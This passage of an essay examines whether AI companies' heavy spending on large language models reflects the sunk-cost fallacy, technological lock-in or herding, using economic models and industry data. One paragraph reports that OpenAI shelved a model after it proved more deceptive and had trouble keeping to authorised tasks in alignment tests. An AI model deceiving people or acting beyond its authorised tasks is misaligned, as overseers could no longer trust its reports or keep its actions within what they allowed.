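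The balance between past and future spending is also evidence against sunk cost, or was until recently. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest spenders' capital expenditure totaled $912 billion from 2022 to 2025. Forecasts from June 2026 put the next two years at $1,845 billion. If one removes $155 billion a year as ordinary business, about $290 billion of extra spending lay in the past at the end of 2025 and more than $1.5 trillion lay ahead. About 84% of the extra spending was therefore still to come, compared with 10% in the radar-proof plane story. Companies that feared wasting $290 billion could have limited the loss by building more slowly. They planned to spend about five times that amount instead, so they presumably expected to gain something from the new spending.

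This argument has two weaknesses. First, escalation means spending more each round, so rising plans do not rule it out. Second, the amount already spent grows relative to the amount still planned. By December 2026 the companies have spent most of this year's budget as well, which brings the total since 2022 to about $1.7 trillion, compared with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Sunk cost could hardly have started the boom, but it could more plausibly prolong it.

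Wachter and Wachter take the spending as evidence of what companies expect. They calculate that the planned investment makes sense if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. But their model assumes that companies invest to maximise their value, which anyone alleging a sunk-cost fallacy disputes. The calculation can therefore show what rational companies would have to believe to spend this much, but not that these companies are rational.

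AI laboratories fairly often abandon expensive work, which companies driven by sunk costs should also find hard to do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, then its largest model, from its service for software developers less than five months after launch, when a cheaper model could do similar work.

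Both cases show managers giving up the product of a costly training run, but not a research direction. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after it shelved the earlier version, and much of what its staff had learned presumably carried over. OpenAI shelved the earlier version because it was unsafe to release, so the decision gives little indication of how the company would respond if a larger model turned out to be no more capable than the last.

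Abandoning a model is easier when it will soon be worth little anyway. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly models lose value, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company and can switch by changing one line of text. A model that enters near the frontier loses half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Its price hardly changes and it works as well as before, but customers leave because better models have arrived. Newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on the platform in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share in the four weeks after Anthropic released its successor.

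These are shares of a market that was growing about twelvefold a year, so the typical frontier model still on sale after a year brought in only about 8% less money on OpenRouter than it had at the start. Zhang and colleagues think OpenRouter has grown faster than the industry, and that the fall would have been 67% to 78% if it had grown only as fast as the largest developers. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models. Large companies that have built and tested systems around one model probably switch more slowly. The pace also depends on the task, even on OpenRouter, where models lose their share of programming use within months but keep their share of translation.

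Even with those allowances, the cost of training an old model gives a laboratory little reason to keep using it. The laboratory must decide every few months whether to pay for a replacement, and each decision is a chance to change course. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between three quarters and six sevenths of what companies invest in individual models only replaces value that older ones have lost.

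The know-how to build the next model lasts longer than the model itself. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it loses 40% to 50% of its value a year, against 96% for a model. A laboratory that left the LLM route would give up that know-how, and might reasonably want to protect it. The sunk cost fallacy can also occur when nothing valuable remains. Someone who goes to a concert in a snowstorm to avoid wasting a ticket is thinking about the price they paid, and executives have the largest loss to admit when a model has lost all its value. Fast depreciation is therefore better evidence against the idea that companies are guarding valuable models than against the idea that their executives can't face having been wrong.

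### What counts in favour of the charge

Many of the people who bet on language models are still in charge. Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta have all told investors, employees and the public what the money is for. If the research on escalation applies to anyone, it should apply to them. In Arkes and Blumer's study, 85% of students who imagined running the company would have finished the radar-proof plane, compared with 64% when it was described as another company's project. But a similar comparison using ski trips found no difference, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion.

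Continuing a project may be rational for an executive even when it harms the company. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager whose career depends on avoiding visible failures may support a bad project until it succeeds. An investor would call this a conflict of interest rather than a fallacy, but the spending would be the same. The usual remedy is to give the decision to someone new. That would be difficult at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and it may not work anyway. A 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists its results as mixed in the entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

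Also, Staw's effect appeared after bad results. Since 2024 these executives have mostly had good news, with more capable models and fast-growing revenue, and investing more after good news needs no special explanation. Personal responsibility would matter most if progress stalled, so it is more a reason to worry about how the companies would react to failure than a likely explanation of what they have done so far.

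Accounting can make stopping look more expensive than it is. When a company buys chips, it spreads the reported cost over the years it expects to use them. Suppose it buys $60 billion of chips and assumes they will last six years. It reports a cost of $10 billion a year, and after two years the chips are on its books at $40 billion. If it then closes the project and sells them for $10 billion, it must report a loss of $30 billion. If it had assumed three years, the chips would be on the books at $20 billion and the loss would be $10 billion. The company's cash position is the same in both cases, but a chief executive who dreads announcing a large loss has more reason to carry on under the longer schedule.

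The big companies depreciate their servers over five or six years, and Zhang and colleagues describe a public dispute with investors over whether that is realistic. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. A long schedule does not prove bad faith, since older chips can keep answering customers' requests after newer ones take over training, but it does delay when a failed investment shows up in profits.

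Long contracts create another kind of pressure. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's commitments on leases it had signed but not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. These commitments are not yet sunk costs, because Microsoft has not spent the money. If it can cancel a lease or pass it to another tenant, it should count the future rent in full when deciding whether to continue. If it can't, it owes the rent either way and should ignore it in that decision, as it should past spending.

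Such contracts can make it worth finishing a project that the company should otherwise stop. In the example at the start of this section, finishing cost $50 billion and earned $40 billion, so the company was right to stop. Now suppose that $30 billion of the $50 billion is rent the company must pay whether or not it finishes. Stopping would lose $30 billion, while finishing would lose only $10 billion. The company should therefore finish, and doing so involves no fallacy, although signing the lease may have been foolish.

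People who want a project to survive can use sunk costs deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who hoped to get plants under construction before opponents noticed, so that the opponents would face "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". An AI company that signs a twenty-year contract for computing power similarly makes it hard for a later board to change its mind. But a data-centre lease commits the company to paying for computing power, most of which could run something other than a language model.

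## Lock-in and neglected alternatives

A data centre can run many kinds of AI, but LLM companies would find it harder to transfer their software, training methods, experienced staff and customers who have arranged their work around the products. Lock-in is a state in which past choices have made one technology cheaper to continue than to replace, even if another might have been better. Unlike the sunk-cost fallacy, in which a manager continues when stopping would be better, lock-in does not require anyone to make a mistake. A manager whose company is locked in is right to continue because the alternative is too far behind, although everyone might have been better off had the industry started with a different technology.

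### How a worse technology can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model of lock-in in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (1989). The model concerns technologies with increasing returns, which improve as more people adopt them. This can happen because engineers learn from use or because users benefit from others using the same technology. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines share it.

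Suppose technology A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains one point with each adoption. Technology B starts at 4 points but gains three with each adoption.

| Points received by | 1st user | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 7th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone chooses A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 145 |
| If everyone chooses B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 | 175 |

The first user compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The second compares 11 with 4 and also takes A. B never gets a user, so it never improves. Together, the ten users end up 30 points worse off than they could have been, although each took the option that was worth more at the time.

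Someone with foresight could have prevented this cheaply by paying B's first two users the 6 and 3 points they would lose, and giving a token sum to the third, who would be indifferent. The cost rises quickly as more people adopt A. After ten have done so, the next user gets 20 points from A. B would need six users before it offered more, and compensating those six for choosing B would cost 51 points.

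Arthur's full model adds chance. Suppose half of all users prefer A by 1.5 points, the other half prefer B by 4.5 points, and each adopter of a technology adds one point to its value for later users. While the numbers of adopters are close, people follow their own taste. Once A is five users ahead, even B's supporters choose it, because the five-point advantage outweighs their preference. B needs a lead of only two to win over A's supporters. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that a lead becomes permanent once it exceeds the other side's preference divided by the value that each adopter adds. If the two kinds of user arrive in random order, A reaches its lead first about 29% of the time, even though users would be better off on average if everyone had B.

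Arthur's model leaves out foresight and ownership, which both matter for AI. Its users cannot wait, and they ignore what later users will do. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody has a reason to subsidise it. AI investors think years ahead, and a start-up that owns a promising method can sell shares in its future profits to pay for the unprofitable early stage.

### The keyboard dispute

The economic historian Paul David gave the theory its most famous example in 1985. Christopher Sholes, who developed the first commercially successful typewriter, arranged the letters so that the type bars would jam less often. Remington put this layout, QWERTY, into production, typists learned it, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and other manufacturers copied it. Jamming later stopped being a problem, but the layout stayed. In 1932 August Dvorak introduced a rival layout that was reportedly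 much faster. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak layout. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a history of that layout, calls the Navy study biased at best and possibly fabricated. Dvorak was a naval officer and held a patent on the keyboard. In the 1950s Earle Strong ran a properly controlled test for the US government. Typists retrained on Dvorak took about a month to recover their old speed, and they then improved less with further practice than QWERTY typists given the same amount.

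If QWERTY is about as good as the alternative, it shows that a standard can last, but not that a bad one can. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three cases: harmless accidents of history, choices that turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known, and errors that people knew about and could have corrected at a profit. Only the third is a market failure. In the example above, if nobody could tell that B would improve three times as fast, the ten users were unlucky. If somebody could tell, one has to explain why that person did not give up 9 points to save 30. Critics who say the AI labs know, or should know, that LLMs are a dead end are alleging the third kind of case, which is the hardest to establish.

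The nuclear reactor is a closer parallel to AI. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) cites research arguing that early military demand tied the industry to light-water reactors, a design less suitable for civilian power. As in AI, a few organisations with very large budgets made the decisions.

### How neural networks came back

A dominant approach to AI has been displaced before. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of whether it is better than its rivals. One of her main examples is neural networks, which waited decades for the right machines.

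Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It competed with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They suspected, without proof, that extra layers would not help much. Most funding and talent went to symbolic AI for years afterwards.

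In a 1996 study based on interviews with participants, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran found that the usual story, in which the proofs killed the field, was too simple. Neural-network researchers already knew of many of the limits, and symbolic AI was already winning money from the US Defense Department's research agency. The book's reputation as a refutation grew partly because it justified a choice the leading laboratories were making anyway. A few researchers carried on, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers.

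Computers were still too slow for large networks. An ordinary processor performs a few operations at a time, whereas a neural network needs huge numbers of multiplications that can run side by side. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to do this well. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections in three days on 1,000 machines. A year later a Stanford group trained one of similar size in a couple of days on three machines fitted with graphics chips.

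Also in 2012, Hinton and two students entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. They had trained it on two graphics chips. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team, and within about two years nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks.

This history partly supports critics of LLMs. The experts of the 1970s were wrong about neural networks, and an approach that had spent decades out of favour succeeded with very little money. But the neglect was not all prejudice. Computers were so slow that even a well-funded researcher in 1975 could not have trained AlexNet, so symbolic AI may have been the sensible choice then. The rest of the field also switched quickly once neural networks clearly won on a public test.

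### What favours language models today

Hooker thought that more specialised chips would make it harder for researchers to pursue unconventional ideas. SIGARCH, the professional group for computer architects, agrees on its blog that because today's chips excel at matrix multiplication, the operation that neural networks use most, an idea that needs something else is unlikely to succeed. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second in low-precision matrix multiplication but only 19.5 trillion in ordinary arithmetic, so a method that cannot use matrix multiplication starts with a sixteenfold disadvantage in speed.

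Inventors sometimes get around the handicap by redesigning their idea to fit the chip. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs. In 2024 they reworked it so that most of its computation was matrix multiplication, which made its core two to eight times faster. Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba layers with transformer layers.

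*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it, instead of writing one token after another. That has not happened so far. Google demonstrated a text-diffusion model a month after the paper appeared, and the start-up Inception was already offering one that ran on standard Nvidia chips.

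These examples also show that the chips suit neural networks in general. A network that learns from video, or from playing games against itself, also runs on matrix multiplication. The hardware may well hold back symbolic AI, but it gives LLMs much less of an advantage over the world models and reinforcement-learning systems that several of the best-known critics prefer.

Software creates a similar barrier. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, 2023) tested how well the most popular machine-learning frameworks work on different types of chip. A framework could lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved to other hardware, and some of those that still worked became too slow to use. The largest companies can afford to fix this. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A university group with an unconventional idea usually cannot, although AI agents that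 can translate whole codebases should make the work cheaper.

Researchers' skills may tie the field to its current methods more firmly than its hardware does. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, reconstructed researchers' careers from 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. Those who worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, were more likely than others to leave universities for companies, as were those whose work was more influential. It is sensible for students to choose thesis topics that lead to jobs, but this leaves fewer people to teach or extend other methods.

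Benchmarks and publication can have the same effect. A new method attracts attention by beating the best existing one on a recognised test, and LLM developers have spent years improving their results on tests made of written questions. A system that learns to predict video can't take most of these tests. ImageNet helped neural networks because every approach could attempt it, and robotics has fewer tests like that. The leading labs also publish fewer details of their methods than they did before ChatGPT, so when outsiders' own attempts fail, they have trouble telling whether the idea was bad or they lacked know-how.

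### Hooker's case against scale

In 2025 Hooker turned from hardware to scaling in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which argues that the link between training computation and performance has become unreliable. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 beats BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker credits better training techniques, including some that add little computation. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining error, not performance on particular tasks. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary by the investor Dubach, quotes her description of scaling as "a painfully simple formula".

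Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the point, because developers can also scale by adding data. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Falcon, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 38 × 10²³. Llama therefore did better with roughly a fifth of the computation, which is a real gain but far smaller than the difference in size suggests. BLOOM, though 22 times the size of the small Llama, took less computation, about 4 × 10²³ operations, because it was trained on only about 0.37 trillion tokens.

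Hooker does not reject language models. She expects progress to come from better synthetic data, better interfaces and computation at the time of answering, which the labs have scaled heavily. Her company, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million in February 2026. It wants models that keep learning without expensive retraining (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). One of its methods keeps a large model's parameters fixed and picks a small add-on network to steer each response. If this works, companies would spend their computing budgets differently but would still need a large model.

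### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research was becoming less diverse. They picked out the AI papers among 1.84 million posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020, and used software to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. They then calculated diversity in three ways. The first measured how evenly papers were spread over topics, and the second measured how different the topics were from each other. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two by multiplying the shares of every pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results. For two topics one unit apart, an even split gives 0.5 (0.5 × 0.5, counted in both directions), while a 90–10 split gives 0.18. Halving the distance between the topics would halve both figures.

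On the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stayed flat from 2017. The share of papers on symbolic methods fell while language and computer vision grew. Several checks also showed this levelling off, including one that sorted topics differently and one that sampled equal numbers of papers from each year. This halt in growth is less alarming than the study's title, although some of the checks showed a decline.

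Research involving companies was less varied than the rest, even in samples of equal size. The difference is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each published. Companies came out narrower in all twelve estimates on the evenness and Rao-Stirling measures, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. Some of the narrowest institutions were universities, including MIT and Stanford.

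These figures end two years before ChatGPT. A later study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, which covers part of the gap, analysed 16,979 papers about language models and found that half of the first authors in 2023 had come from other areas of computer science. Large technology companies' share of the papers fell that year, mostly because Google and others published less. This confirms that LLMs drew in researchers and that companies grew more secretive, but the study did not measure the variety of AI research as a whole.

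### Chollet's estimate of the cost

Neglecting other approaches has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. François Chollet estimated this cost in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. In his view, OpenAI had caused the leading labs to stop publishing their best research, and the excitement over LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He recalled that far fewer people worked on AI in 2015 and 2016 but that they explored more directions, and he thought progress had been faster.

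The figures from Klinger and colleagues partly support this memory, since variety was still growing in those years. But variety stopped growing in 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, so OpenAI can hardly have started the trend.

Chollet's estimate also assumes that the researchers who moved to LLMs would otherwise have found a better route, and that the boom did little to help such a route. But the boom has enlarged the whole field. If alternatives received half of a $1 billion research budget before it and receive 2% of a $100 billion budget now, their funding has quadrupled even though their share has fallen. Whether they are better off depends on what they need. More money can buy chips, but it may not help an approach whose few specialists have all left for higher salaries.

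There is a good economic reason to expect too little private investment in alternatives. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining an alternative. Society benefits from having a fallback, but whoever maintains it receives only part of that benefit, so most researchers work on the dominant technology. The model predicts that alternatives will be neglected, but not whether any particular one would have led to AGI.

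Chollet has since become more optimistic. His test, ARC-AGI, consists of visual puzzles designed to need little prior knowledge. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, solved 76% of the puzzles in the first version of the test, and 88% when it used far more computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, but said o3 was not AGI. The next month he announced Ndea, a company that combines neural networks with program synthesis, the automatic construction of small programs to solve new problems. In 2025 he said he expected AGI in about five years instead of ten.

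That forecast is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim. If AGI arrives around 2030 despite a delay of five to ten years, the field would have reached it between 2020 and 2025 had it not been distracted. Few people would believe this, given that the period began with GPT-3. Either the delay was smaller than Chollet thought, or work on LLMs has since made up much of the lost time.

### What the rivals now receive

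Investors have backed alternatives. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models, the same amount Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence and was reportedly seeking about $1 billion. Kahn reports that the company will concentrate on reinforcement learning instead of training on a fixed body of data. Jerry Tworek, a former senior OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation to look for new ways for systems to keep learning. World Labs, led by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, had raised $230 million by September 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space.

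Their results are promising but limited. LeCun's former group at Meta trained the model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm in a laboratory it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. World Labs sells a product that turns text or pictures into explorable 3D scenes. Neither system does the general office or research work that LLM agents now do.

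Some small systems have beaten LLMs at a narrow task, at least for a while. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a network with 7 million parameters that solved 45% of the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test and 8% in the harder second one. It outscored several LLMs thousands of times its size. Two months later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved more than half of the puzzles in the second test.

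Other proposals would keep language models but make them smaller. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing one giant model with a group of smaller, specialized models. For instance, a small general model would split up a question about a new drug, send the parts to a legal model and a biochemistry model, and combine their answers. Each specialized model would learn from exercises generated from a formal map of its subject. A company could adopt this plan and keep most of its chips, software and staff, so if the industry ignored the plan, lock-in would be a poor explanation.

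Investment in alternatives weakens the charge of lock-in. In Arthur's model, nobody adopts the losing technology once its rival has a decisive lead, but investors have put billions into alternatives while LLMs are further ahead than ever. They are acting like a sponsor who pays the losing technology's first users. The incumbents are hedging too, as Google DeepMind does by developing world models alongside Gemini.

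The sums are still very unequal. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion, or AMI Labs' $1 billion about every ten hours. But much of that spending serves existing customers, and researchers can show that a new idea works without a matching budget. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight chips. A billion dollars would also cover several training runs as expensive as GPT-4's, which Sam Altman said cost over $100 million.

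A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop these companies from showing that an idea works. Lock-in would matter more at the next stage, when a method that had succeeded in the laboratory needed tens of billions of dollars, new software and customers willing to switch. No rival to LLMs has yet reached that stage, so nobody knows whether the industry would reject one. Methods that fit inside an LLM, however, have been adopted quickly. The training behind reasoning models spread through the industry within months.

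## Imitation among laboratories

The labs that took up reasoning models after OpenAI may have done so because they saw that the method worked, or mainly because OpenAI had adopted it. Critics who accuse the labs of herding mean something like the second reason. Herding is copying others' choices while giving little or no weight to one's own information. Unlike sunk cost, herding could explain why xAI and DeepSeek chose language models when they had nothing invested in them.

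### What LeCun and Sutskever allege

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. In a January 2026 New York Times interview, which appears in DT Next's *AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching into a dead end*, he described a "herd effect" in which "everyone in Silicon Valley has to work on the same thing". He thinks this leaves little room for approaches that may be more promising in the long run.

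That June, LeCun explained the cause at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* paraphrases him as saying that the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk deviating. He called the resulting belief "a bit of a delusion". He also said that LLMs are useful, and better than people at translation and some programming.

Ilya Sutskever had made a similar complaint in November 2025 in *Ilya Sutskever*, his podcast interview with Patel. He said that scaling had so dominated the field that "everyone started to do the same thing", and that there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". But he also gave a reasonable explanation for this. A company that added data and computation to pretraining knew it would get a better model, whereas a company that told its researchers to discover something might get nothing. If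 every company looks at the evidence and picks the safer investment, they will all make the same choice without copying one another.

LeCun, like Sutskever, has a company that would gain if investors believed the charge. He also says the good ideas now come from China rather than Silicon Valley, but the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build LLMs too. Either companies are imitating one another well beyond Silicon Valley, or something other than local fashion attracts them to language models.

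### Copying because others may know something

Sensible people can form a herd without any desire to conform. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. All of them start out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That cancels out their own tip for B, so they fall back on the initial preference and pick A too. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have picked A with either tip, and so reasons as the second did and picks A. The other 97 do the same, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

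*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), gave this process its usual name, an informational cascade. A cascade begins when it makes sense for people to follow those who decided before them, regardless of their own information.

Suppose AI firms choose one after another between two research routes, A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Each firm runs a private study that has a two-in-three chance of being right about which route is better. It can see which routes earlier firms chose but not the results of their studies. When the evidence is tied, it follows its own study.

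The first firm follows its own study. So does the second, because a study that contradicts the first firm's choice only makes the evidence even. Both choices therefore reveal what the studies found. If both firms chose A, the third firm knows that two studies favoured A. A study is twice as likely to be right as wrong, so each doubles the odds on A, bringing them to 4 to 1. If the third firm's own study favours B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so it still chooses A. The fourth firm can work out that the third would have chosen A whatever its study found, so it learns nothing from that choice. It too starts from odds of 4 to 1 and ignores its own study, as does every firm after it.

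If the first two firms choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the next two firms are in the same position as the first two were. The table shows the chances when A is in fact the better route.

| First two studies | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour A | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Every later firm chooses A |
| Both favour B | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Every later firm chooses B |
| One favours each | 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 | The next two firms start again |

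In each round, the industry is four times as likely to herd onto the right route as onto the wrong one, so it settles on the wrong route one time in five. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a firm with tied evidence tosses a coin instead of following its own study. That raises the figure to two in seven, because the toss can lead a firm to choose against its study, and later firms see only the choice.

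The hundredth firm in the herd is no better informed than the third, because the herd's choices reflect a lead of only two studies. A hundred firms on the same route are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. If 101 firms instead published their studies and followed the majority, they would choose wrongly less than once in a thousand times. With only nine firms, roughly the number of leading AI labs, the majority of the studies would still be wrong about 14% of the time, so herding would add little to the risk of error.

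These herds are also easy to break. Suppose someone publishes a finding in favour of B that is as reliable as one firm's private study. The odds on A drop from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so the next firm whose own study favours B faces even odds and follows its own study. This holds whether ten firms or ten thousand have already chosen A. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private information is right 75% of the time, a queue of 1,000 ends up in the right herd 81% of the time with no public findings and 98% of the time with an average of ten.

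AI labs get far more public evidence than that. They publish test scores, and outsiders can try most new models within days. Engineers who change employers take what they have learned with them, so the poaching that LeCun complains about spreads evidence as well as habits. A mistaken cascade about how well LLMs work should therefore not last long. The cascade model supports critics more on the alternatives to LLMs, because hardly anyone has built one on the same scale and there is little public evidence about them.

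Economists have questioned how far the theory applies to investment. In the basic model, a firm either invests or does not. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) discusses the objection that herds disappear once firms can choose how much to invest, because a doubtful firm would spend less and the others could infer its doubts from its budget. Chari and Kehoe reply that herds can survive if investors also choose when to invest. In AI, a rival would have trouble inferring doubts about language models from the spending totals that large technology companies publish.

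People may also trust their own information more than the theory assumes. In a 1997 experiment, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had people guess in turn which of two urns someone was drawing balls from, and cascades formed much as predicted. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran another experiment and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than correct reasoning about probabilities.

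### Copying for the sake of reputation

A manager may copy others without believing that they know anything. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that managers sometimes ignore good private information and mimic other managers' investments because they worry about their standing in the job market. This is bad for society but can be rational for the manager. Lecture slides titled *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) give the key assumption that able managers tend to receive the same informative signals, while the others receive only noise. A manager who agrees with the rest therefore looks able and can share the blame if they are all wrong.

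For example, suppose that half of all managers are able. The able ones all get the same reading of the market, which is right two-thirds of the time, and the others get readings no better than a coin toss. One manager invests in a project and it fails. Employers now judge a second manager, assuming that both acted on their own readings. If the second manager also invested, employers should think it 55% likely that the manager is able. If the second manager stayed out, they should think it only 44% likely, even though staying out was the right decision. This is because able managers always get the same reading, so two managers who disagree can't both be able, while two who both invested may be able managers misled by the same sound but unlucky reading.

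This fits some people in AI better than others. A partner in a venture fund or the hired head of a research division can be dismissed, and will find it easier to explain a failed language model than a failed experiment that no competitor was trying. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so he does not need to worry about dismissal. Devenow and Welch (1996) note that managers may hide in the herd to avoid being evaluated, but may also "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

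### Copying to look legitimate

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (2000) gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike: pressure from governments and others they depend on, shared professional training, and imitation under uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know what works copies respected ones, partly because that makes it look competent.

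One of their cases was WNET, a New York public television station facing severe budget cuts. Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* that consultants advised the station to replace its many small, independent departments with a more centralised structure so that it would seem modern. The station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. Harrison adds that organisations also grow alike when employees move between them, which is close to LeCun's point about engineers.

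Powell later limited the theory in a lecture, *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023). He said that where competition is fierce and performance decides who survives, organisations in the same niche will become similar anyway. Imitation for the sake of legitimacy matters when those pressures are weaker and success is ambiguous or unpredictable.

Customers can test two coding agents and buy the better one, so competition alone could make AI labs' products similar. Nobody can yet test whether a research programme will lead to AGI, so imitation could explain more of the similarity between the labs' research programmes. Their use of the word "superintelligence" may be a small example of imitation. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November. Using the word costs a company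 almost nothing and lets it signal to investors and recruits that it is among the leaders. The wish to send that signal is a less plausible explanation for spending $100 billion.

### What Google copied

Google is the best test of whether the industry simply copied ChatGPT, because it already had a similar system. It announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, and the following year one of its engineers became convinced that LaMDA was sentient.

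Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcast host John Collison in 2026 that Google had conceived the product that became ChatGPT but held it back. The version he saw produced too much toxic output, he said, because Google had not yet fully trained it on human feedback, and the company's experience with search had given it a higher standard for what it would release. In 2022 Google offered the public only a restricted version in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Pichai also conceded that Google may have missed a signal from programming, where the improvement from one GPT model to the next was easier to see.

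This account flatters Google, since it presents a missed opportunity as high standards. But Google had announced LaMDA well before ChatGPT appeared, so it did not copy the idea of a conversational language model.

Google followed OpenAI in releasing a chatbot. It announced Bard in February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and opened it to the public in March. Bard initially ran on a version of LaMDA. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google had evidently lowered its standard for release, or at least hurried.

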